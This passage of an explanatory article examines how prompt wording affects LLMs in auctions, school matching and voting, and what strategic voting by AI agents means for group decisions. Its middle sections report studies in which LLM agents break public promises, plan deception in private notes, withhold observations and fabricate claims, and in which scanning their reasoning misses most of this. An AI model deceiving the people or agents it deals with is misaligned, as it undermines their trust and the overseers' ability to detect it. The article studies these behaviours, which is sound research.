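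All four models bid closer to their values on average. Gemma's average bid went from $5.30 below its value to $0.30 below, and GPT-4o's from $3.30 below to $0.50 below.

Zhu and colleagues then kept the original forms and changed only the text. In the school task, each of four students ranked four schools, and the error was the share of the six school pairs that a student put in the wrong order. In the auction, the error was the average distance between bid and value.

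| Added text | School ranking error | Bid error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | about $3.20 |
| Why the truth is safe | 0.2% | $1.95 |
| The possible payoffs, laid out | 1.7% | $1.29 |
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8% | not tested |
| Think two rejections ahead | 5.1% | not tested |
| What will the others do? | 5.1% | $3.93 |
| What do the others think you will do? | 9.1% | $3.87 |
| Act as a risk-averse person | about 19% | $4.71 |

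The safety text for schools began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate." It then explained that a student's ranking affects the order in which the procedure considers the student for each school, not whether it considers them. This makes lying pointless, but the text didn't instruct the models to be truthful. Adding it reduced swaps from about one pair of schools in every four lists to about one in every 80.

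The payoff text for the auction listed outcomes, but it also explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the winner pays. That is also the main idea of the safety text, so the two texts may have succeeded in the auction for the same reason.

The auction evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Both improvements were statistically significant when tested individually, but neither quite reached the usual 5% threshold after correction for all 20 prompts Zhu and colleagues compared. In the school task, laying out the payoffs reduced the error for all four models.

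The harmful prompts mostly asked questions. One asked which school the student would try after a rejection, and whether that should affect the student's ranking. The right answer is no, but the question implies that it might be yes. Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 12.7% with this prompt, while Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts lead a model to think strategically without helping it reach the right conclusion.

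One question about other bidders did seem to reduce the bid error, which fell from $3.16 to $2.13 when the LLM was told that everyone was rational and asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would adopt. This question also contains a hint, but the hint points toward the right answer.

The risk-averse role worsened the models' choices the most, even though attitudes to risk are irrelevant when one report is best whatever happens. Describing the same auction payoffs as gains or as losses had no consistent effect. For these models, a role that implied a way of behaving affected their choices much more than a change in emphasis did.

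### Better choices without better explanations

Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan, which Zhu and colleagues compared with the bid. When a plan named an amount, that amount almost always matched the bid, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 for each of the four models.

However, the plans didn't show why some prompts worked. The safety text reduced the bid error by more than a third, yet none of the 600 plans written under it repeated the idea that a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. Laying out the payoffs reduced the error even more, but the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33%.

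An instruction to consider the worst case for each possible bid had the reverse effect. The share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bid error barely fell, from $3.24 to $3.07. Judging the prompts by the plans would have favored this one over the two that worked.

GPT-4o also planned to bid below its value about as often in first-price auctions (66%), where that is sensible, as in second-price auctions (68%), where it is a mistake. An LLM voter might likewise apply advice that suits plurality, such as abandoning a weak favourite, to a Borda election where burying a rival would work better.

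Zhu and colleagues asked for plans of at most 50 words and scored them mainly with a program that looked for certain phrases. A model could therefore have used the safety idea without writing it down, or written it in words the program missed.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another gap between models' explanations and their choices. They gave nine models a public promise in each of six simple games, then let them choose their actions privately. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Most models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers had written the promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own. Still, searching the reasoning for words like "lie" or "deceive" would have missed most of the broken promises.

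### Stronger models can still misread a description

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeat the auction experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are not the newest models, but their average bid error was already only $0.03, so the helpful texts had almost nothing to improve. An LLM judge also found that 45% of their plans gave a reason why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans.

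One accurate rewording nevertheless caused serious errors. In it, the winner would pay a "price to win" equal to the highest bid among the other players, which is the second-price rule without the words "second-highest". GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their exact values, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70.

Many of Sonnet 5's plans formally derived the best bid for the wrong kind of auction, a first-price auction. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. Values in the experiment averaged $24.50, so always following that formula would make bids about $8.20 too low on average. The observed error was close to this, which suggests that Sonnet 5 made the same mistake in almost every auction with this wording.

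Weaker models often made mistakes because they couldn't work out the best bid. Sonnet 5 could, but it misidentified the auction. A capable LLM voter could similarly misread an unfamiliar description of a voting rule, for instance by counting approval ballots as if they were rankings.

### Prompts that suggest the behaviour they measure

A prompt can also influence behaviour by suggesting what the experiment is about. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed five agents in the same six games for ten rounds. This time the agents made their own promises. Each round, they wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then privately chose one. In the game with the most obvious temptation, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one.

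GPT-5.2 broke its promises 96.7% of the time in this game. In more than 90% of those cases, it had already described the deception in its private plan. Most models in the one-shot experiment had broken promises without comment, whereas the models in this game planned the deception.

The prompts may explain much of the difference. They called the situation a "strategic game", told each agent to "maximize your outcome", and asked separately what it planned to do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two answers could differ. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that covers all of these experiments, argues that agents given a planning stage use it to plan deception, and concludes that this kind of protocol "scaffolds the deception it measures".

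Under the same prompts, however, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. It had much less to gain from lying in that game.

In a third experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*) removed the payoff tables, the compulsory announcements and every mention of deception or strategy. Four copies of GPT-5.4 explored a small world and tried to keep a settlement supplied with food and water. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region and had a private one-sentence goal. The agents could send any messages they liked, or none. All four goals favoured the settlement's survival in 50 runs, were competitive in another 50 and were mixed in the last 50.

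Deception remained. A program compared each message with what its sender had actually observed, and classified the following shares as deceptive.

| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| All aligned with the settlement | 28.65% |
| All competitive | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

The aligned agents probably weren't scheming against each other. Unplanned deception was about four times as common as planned deception in their rounds, while planned deception was four times as common among the competitive agents. As supplies ran down, fabricated claims also became two to seven times as frequent. Some of the aligned agents' false claims may have been errors made under pressure, just as a near miss in the voting benchmark may be a miscount.

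The form of planned deception also changed. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, depending on the goals, the agents kept quiet about what they had found instead of sending a deceptive message. They couldn't do this in the restaurant game, where every agent had to announce something.

The three experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing 96.7% with 28.65% doesn't show how the words "strategic game" affected deception. The agents in the simulation also wrote a private plan in every round, which may itself have encouraged planning. A better test would run the same simulation with and without the suggestive words.

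Two other studies compared prompts with and without permission to deceive, and both found that permission increased deception that was already occurring. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other deceived at a rate above 84% even when the prompt didn't mention deception. Permission made deception more frequent without raising the agents' win rates. GPT-5's measure of deception density, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.78. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs* (2026), agents who shared resources and could attack each other sometimes lied without permission and lied more often with it, mostly by bluffing about their next target.

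### Which effects should shrink as models improve?

These experiments changed three different things, and the benchmark's four prompts mostly change a fourth.

| Experiment | What the wording changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | How the prompt described the consequences of a vote | Who lives and who dies, if the reader fills the gaps |
| Zhu and colleagues | Explanations, questions and assigned roles | The rules and the best choice |
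| Shi and colleagues, settlement simulation | The whole setting, including cues about strategy | Very little |
| The voting benchmark | Goals, permission, honesty and role | The election and the explanation of the rule |

When a wording effect comes from a model's failure to work something out, it should shrink in stronger models, which can do the reasoning themselves. The safety text helped only models that hadn't worked out why telling the truth was safe, and part of Wang and Zhang's effect may come from models that missed that option A was safe.

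Other wording effects need not shrink as models improve. If a wording changes a model's goal, better reasoning will help the model achieve the new goal. A very capable model might recognize that option A is safe and still choose B because the prompt drew its attention to everyone's survival. Permission and assigned roles may work in the same way. A strong model can also make a large and consistent error for a different reason, which is that it mistakes the description for the wrong textbook problem.

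The benchmark's four prompts share one explanation of each voting rule, so it can't detect effects like those of the safety text. It could easily test for them by adding a useful fact to the explanation, such as that under Borda a voter takes points from a rival by ranking it lower. It could not add a promise that voting truthfully is safe, because under these rules it sometimes isn't. If the added fact raised the discovery rate while the goal stayed the same, the model had been willing to manipulate but hadn't found out how.

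### Predictions for the four prompts

The effect of the sincere prompt is the hardest to predict from these results, because none of them comes from telling models to be truthful. The safety text made models more truthful by giving them a reason to be, and that reason doesn't hold in an election where a voter can gain by voting insincerely.

The strategic prompt combines permission with a goal. The studies of permission suggest that permission will produce more misreports, but not necessarily better ones. A weaker model could therefore produce more near misses and false manipulations along with more discoveries. In a strong model, the goal should mainly produce profitable ballots, since the model can check whether a misreport helps before casting it.

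Wang and Zhang's result shows that wording can shift a vote toward cooperation without any instruction to cooperate. The civic prompt probably won't have an effect of the same size, because their collective wording described everyone's survival, whereas the civic prompt only remarks that honesty is important. An effect of a few points, like the one Hoshino and colleagues found when they renamed a matching market, would be hard to detect with 300 manipulable elections. Any effect could persist in stronger models, because it depends on how much weight a model gives to honesty, not on how well it counts.

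The expert prompt calls for calculation but gives no information that would help. The prompt about worst cases in the auctions was similar, and it changed the models' explanations without improving their bids. Weaker LLM voters may therefore gain little from being called experts. Stronger ones can do the calculation, but the role might lead them to recall a standard result instead of counting the ballots they are given. If so, their errors would probably cluster under particular voting rules, as Sonnet 5's did under one description of an auction.

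## Does it matter for real group decisions whether an LLM votes strategically?

Whether an LLM votes strategically matters most in small groups whose members can see or predict each other's votes, especially when several voters are copies of one model. The benchmark covers only part of that situation, because its LLM voter sees the other four ballots and is the only voter who can vote strategically. Real voters seldom know the other ballots and can't assume that everyone else is voting sincerely.

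### Voting without seeing the other ballots

A voter who can't see the other ballots has to weigh the elections in which misreporting helps against those in which it hurts. The *expected gain* from misreporting is the average change in the winner's value to the voter, with each possible set of other ballots weighted by how likely the voter thinks it is.

In the earlier matched pair of Borda elections, burying *b* elected *a* instead of *b* when voter 1 cast *b*, *a*, *c*, but elected *c* instead of *b* when voter 1 cast *c*, *b*, *a*. Suppose the LLM voter knows the other three ballots but not voter 1's, and gives the first case a probability of p. If it values *a*, *b* and *c* at 2, 1 and 0, its expected gain from burying *b* is p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.5. If it values them at 1, 0.6 and 0, it gains 0.4 in the first case and loses 0.6 in the second, so p must be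 above 0.6.

Now suppose the LLM voter knows nothing about the others and assumes every ranking is equally likely, as it is in the benchmark. Four voters with six possible rankings each can vote in 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. If ties go to *b*, then *a*, then *c*, counting all of these gives the following chances of winning.

| LLM voter's ballot | a wins | b wins | c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (sincere) | 50.9% | 36.9% | 12.2% |
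| a, c, b (burying b) | 53.9% | 21.0% | 25.2% |

Burying *b* raises the favourite's chance by 3 points and doubles the chance of the worst result, so it would help only a voter who considered *b* barely better than *c*. The 3-point gain comes from the tie-breaking order, which favours *b*. If ties were broken at random, burying *b* would only transfer some of *b*'s chance of winning to *c*.

So a good strategist that couldn't see the other ballots would usually vote sincerely here, and a high discovery rate in the benchmark wouldn't predict many misreports in a secret ballot.

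Most real voters know something about how others will vote, but not everything. In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia ask which rules make sincerity the best policy for voters with reasonable but uncertain beliefs about other votes. A rule meets their strict standard only if no misreport increases the voter's expected benefit, for any values consistent with the voter's ranking of the alternatives. Many rules meet it when the voter believes every ranking is equally likely, but earlier work found that even a slight change to that belief can bring back the incentive to misreport.

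Plurality does much better. It meets the standard for every belief that Halpern and colleagues call *top-choice correlated*. Roughly, a voter with such a belief would think its favourite at least as likely as a rival to have the larger vote total, if it knew the two totals but not which belonged to which. People who take their own opinion as some evidence of what others think have beliefs of this kind.

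To see why this is enough, consider a voter who likes *a* best but might vote for *b* to stop *c*. That vote helps if *b* is one vote short of beating *c* and *a* is further behind. Each such case has a mirror image in which *a* is one vote short and *b* is further behind, so a vote for *a* stops *c*. The voter considers the mirror image at least as likely and gains more from it because its favourite wins, so voting for *a* is the better bet.

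Borda fails the same test for any number of voters, even under a standard model in which everyone else's ranking is a noisy copy of the voter's own. Every other rule that gives fixed points for each place on the ballot also fails when there are three candidates and enough voters. Copeland fails in some small elections.

This is a point in favour of plurality, but it depends on the voter not knowing too much about how others will vote. Ralph Nader's supporters knew from the polls that he was well behind, so their beliefs weren't top-choice correlated, and voting for Gore could make sense. An LLM voter with access to polls, past votes or a running tally may be in the same position.

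### Several strategists at once

In the original five-voter Borda election, voter 3 and the LLM both have the true ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, and either can elect *a* by burying *b*. Voter 1 ranks *b* first and *a* second, and can defend *b* by reporting *b*, *c*, *a*, which buries *a*. If voters 2 and 4 stay sincere, the winner depends on the other three as follows, with the scores of *a*, *b* and *c* in brackets.

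| | Neither voter 3 nor the LLM buries b | One of them does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 is sincere | b (6, 6, 3) | a (6, 5, 4) | a (6, 4, 5) |
| Voter 1 buries a | b (5, 6, 4) | b (5, 5, 5) | c (5, 4, 6) |

The bottom right cell is the earlier case in which burying backfired. Any one of the three could have prevented it by voting sincerely. The result also leaves the average voter 0.6 points worse off than under sincere voting, because by the voters' true rankings *a* and *b* are each worth 6 points in total and *c* only 3.

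This can happen even if every voter calculates correctly. The LLM and voter 3 may each have worked out that burying *b* elects *a* if everyone else is sincere. Burying *a* would be the right defence if only one of them did this, and voter 1's only mistake may have been not expecting both to.

If the LLM and voter 3 are copies of one model with the same ranking and the same prompt, they will probably cast the same ballot, so the middle column of the table becomes rare. If voter 1 knew this, it would have no reason to bury *a*, because burying *a* makes no difference if neither copy buries *b* and elects *c* if both do. But if voter 1 treated the copies as two independent people, it might well bury *a*. If all three voters are copies that always bury the strongest rival to their favorite, they elect *c* every time.

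The closest evidence on how similar copies of a model are concerns their mistakes rather than misreports. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on questions with known answers, such as whether a program was correct. They then estimated how correlated the errors were, from 0 (independent) to 1 (entirely from a shared source). For repeated answers from the same model, the median was 1.00, even at a temperature that let the answers vary, and a majority of three such answers was hardly better than a single answer. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

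At a correlation of 0.6, their formula implies that an extremely large committee of agents, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. If the agents' errors were independent, the committee would almost never be wrong.

The comparison with strategic voting is loose, because Li and Hai's models all judged the same questions, while voters with different rankings face different problems, and a misreport isn't necessarily an error. Still, a designer shouldn't count on five copies of one model to behave like five separate voters, or assume that mixing model families fixes this.

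### Better or worse for the group?

People usually object to strategic voting because it makes the result depend on something other than what people want. In the Borda election, *b* wins if everyone is sincere and *a* wins if only the LLM buries *b*, though nobody's preferences have changed. If two clients' agents can find strategic ballots and a third client's agent can't, the first two may win because they have better software. Human voters also differ in skill, but few of them calculate much before voting. Among LLMs, the gap could depend on which model each client can afford.

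Strategic ballots also make the count a less accurate record of opinion. After the LLM buries *b*, alternative *c* has 4 points instead of 3, though no voter likes it more. A group that uses these totals to choose a reserve option therefore relies on false information.

The strongest argument for strategic voting comes from groups whose members have different information. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023), an earlier theoretical paper by some of the researchers behind the hiring experiment, studies a choice between two options whose merits depend on an unknown fact. Its example is whether to adopt stricter rules against a virus that may or may not be dangerous. In the paper, a decision counts as good if a majority would favour it once they knew the fact.

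Suppose every voter wants the strict rules only if the virus is dangerous, and their private signals are as lopsided as in the biased version of the hiring experiment. If the virus is dangerous, 80% of voters get a worrying signal, and if it isn't, 60% still do, so a large group whose members vote by their own signals adopts the rules either way.

If voters with a worrying signal vote for the rules only 70% of the time and everyone else votes against, support is 0.7 × 80% = 56% when the virus is dangerous and 0.7 × 60% = 42% when it isn't. A large group will then almost always make the right decision, even though many members vote against their own signal.

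Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a pattern of voting stable if no coalition could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its votes together. As the group grows, every stable pattern leads to the good decision with a probability approaching 1. The same is true when everyone votes by their own signal, but only if the signals aren't lopsided, and here they are. If everyone votes as if they were deciding alone, it's true only when that pattern is also stable.

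This does not apply to the Borda election, where there is no hidden fact to discover. The voters there want different things, so burying *b* takes the win from some of them and gives it to others. Agents voting on which answer to a problem is right are more like the voters in the virus example, provided their shared goal is to choose the right one. An agent that buries a rival's answer so that its own wins makes the group's result worse.

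### Is a strategic ballot a lie?

An agent that votes on behalf of a client has a further reason to be strategic. The client in the Borda election wants *a*, but *b* wins if the agent votes sincerely. A client who later learned that another ballot would have elected *a* might reasonably feel let down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published general principles that bear on this. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes what Anthropic wants its Claude models to be. Anthropic's summary of the document lists "being honest" as part of being ethical and makes being "genuinely helpful" a separate aim. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a formal framework for model behaviour introduced in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Honesty seems to favour a sincere ballot, and helpfulness the ballot that gets a better result, but these aims conflict only if a strategic ballot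 is dishonest.

Lying is, roughly, telling someone something you believe is false so that they will believe it. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore was helping to elect him, not telling anyone that Gore was their favourite, and the people counting the ballots drew no conclusion about whom the voter really preferred. On this view, a ballot is a move under known rules, like a low bid in an auction.

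The argument is weaker for ranked ballots, where it depends on the form's wording. Ranking *a*, *c*, *b* is a false answer if the form asks voters to list the alternatives in order of preference, but not if it asks them to submit any valid ranking. Leaving a second choice off an approval ballot is even harder to call a lie, since the voter never said where they would stop approving alternatives.

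It also matters who reads the ballot and what they use it for. A secret ballot is only counted. A poll before the vote is meant to inform the other voters, so a false answer there is much closer to a lie. An agent that told the group "I prefer *c* to *b*" during the discussion would be lying. Even a ballot can mislead if the members of an online organization can read each other's votes and treat them as opinions.

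An agent can be honest with its client regardless of what it owes the group. It can explain that it ranked *b* last to help *a*, what it assumed about the other ballots, and what would happen if that assumption was wrong. It can also ask beforehand whether to vote strategically, since some clients would rather lose than misstate their views. But this doesn't resolve the conflict between clients, because if every agent casts the ballot that looks best for its own client, the result can be the one in the last cell of the table, which three of the five clients like least.

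### A voter in Los Angeles

People already ask LLMs for help with strategic voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot for the June 2026 primary and asked Claude whom to vote for. When Claude declined, she asked it to find links to well-regarded progressive groups and help her with strategic voting options.

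This time Taylor got voter guides and a description of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to help stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member to Bass's left.

Whether this was good tactical advice depends on whether Pratt was more likely to beat Bass or Raman. Unless somebody won a majority, the top two candidates would go on to a second vote in November. Pratt could get there only by finishing ahead of Bass or Raman, so a vote against him did the most good if it went to the one he was more likely to beat.

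The polls suggested this was Raman. In early May, Emerson College Polling's *Bass leads primary for LA Mayor with 30% support* (2026) had Bass ahead of the other two. Later that month, *LA mayoral race tightens as incumbent Bass fights for re-election* (Haskell, 2026) reported a poll with Bass at 26%, Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22%, with a margin of error of 3 points. A Democratic strategist quoted in *Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass seeks reelection* (Blood, 2026) expected Bass to advance, probably with Pratt.

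The advice may be defensible. A voter who thought Pratt would reach November anyway might have wanted Bass, as the stronger opponent, to face him there. "Stop Pratt" could mean keeping him out of the November vote or beating him in it, and the two goals can call for different ballots. The newspaper report doesn't give Claude's reasoning or the date of the conversation.

Bass came first and Raman second. Late mail-in ballots turned the count in Raman's favour, and she finished about 3.5 percentage points ahead of Pratt. Raman then beat Bass in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nithya Raman defeats Bass to become next L.A. mayor* (2026).

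One voter made no difference to any of this, but the same advice to many voters could have. If just over 3.5% of the electorate had switched from Raman to Bass to stop Pratt, they would have put him in the second vote. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. Most of them presumably don't ask for tactical advice, and different questions get different answers, but a chatbot that gives thousands of like-minded people the same tactical advice can change the result it based that advice on.

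The case is weak evidence about whether Claude would itself vote strategically, because Claude was advising, not voting, and Taylor was torn between candidates, so nobody knows what her sincere ballot would have been. We can't isolate the effect of the word "strategic" either, because her second request also mentioned progressive groups and asked for sources.

### What designers can do

The simplest remedy is to use a strategy-proof rule where one fits the decision. A group can choose between two options by majority vote, and it can set an amount, such as a budget, by taking the median proposal. Suppose three agents want to spend 10, 40 and 50. If the group takes the average, 33.3, the third agent can claim to want 90 and raise the result to 46.7, much closer to the 50 it wants. The median is 40 whether that agent says 50 or 90.

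When there are three or more options with no natural order, any such rule either has a dictator or leaves a good deal to chance. Green-Armytage's results suggest that ranked-choice voting would reduce the problem of voters following the polls instead of supporting their favourite, but not remove it. A researcher at FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, goes further in The Intercept's *Democratic Socialist Overcomes GOP-Funded Opponent to Advance in Los Angeles Mayor Race* (2026), saying it would solve the problem.

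Hiding the ballots until everyone has voted is easy and would probably reduce strategic voting. In the experiment by Kube and Puppe, far fewer people manipulated when they couldn't see the others' votes. On a public blockchain, voters can first publish a locked version of their ballot and unlock it after the deadline. Secrecy protects less when the voters are copies of one model, because a copy that has the others' rankings may be able to predict their ballots by working out how it would vote with those rankings.

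Designers can also take the strategic decision away from the agent by asking it only to rank or score the options, telling it to give its honest judgment, and leaving out the running tally and any mention of winning. This works well when the agents are all looking for the right answer. It works less well when they represent different clients, because a client whose agent ignores the instruction gains an advantage over those whose agents follow it.

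Even with these measures, a company still needs to test its actual prompt. It can generate elections with the rule and group size it uses, run an oracle on them and see how often its agents misreport their preferences. The test should include the whole prompt, with any system message, because a line such as "get the best result for your client" may affect the votes more than its author intended. The company should also repeat the test whenever the model changes.

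A similar check is possible after real votes if there is a record of the preferences each agent was supposed to have. An auditor can replace one agent's ballot with the sincere one, recount, and see whether the winner changes, then do the same with all the agents' ballots at once. The second recount matters because several insincere ballots together can change a result that none of them would change alone.
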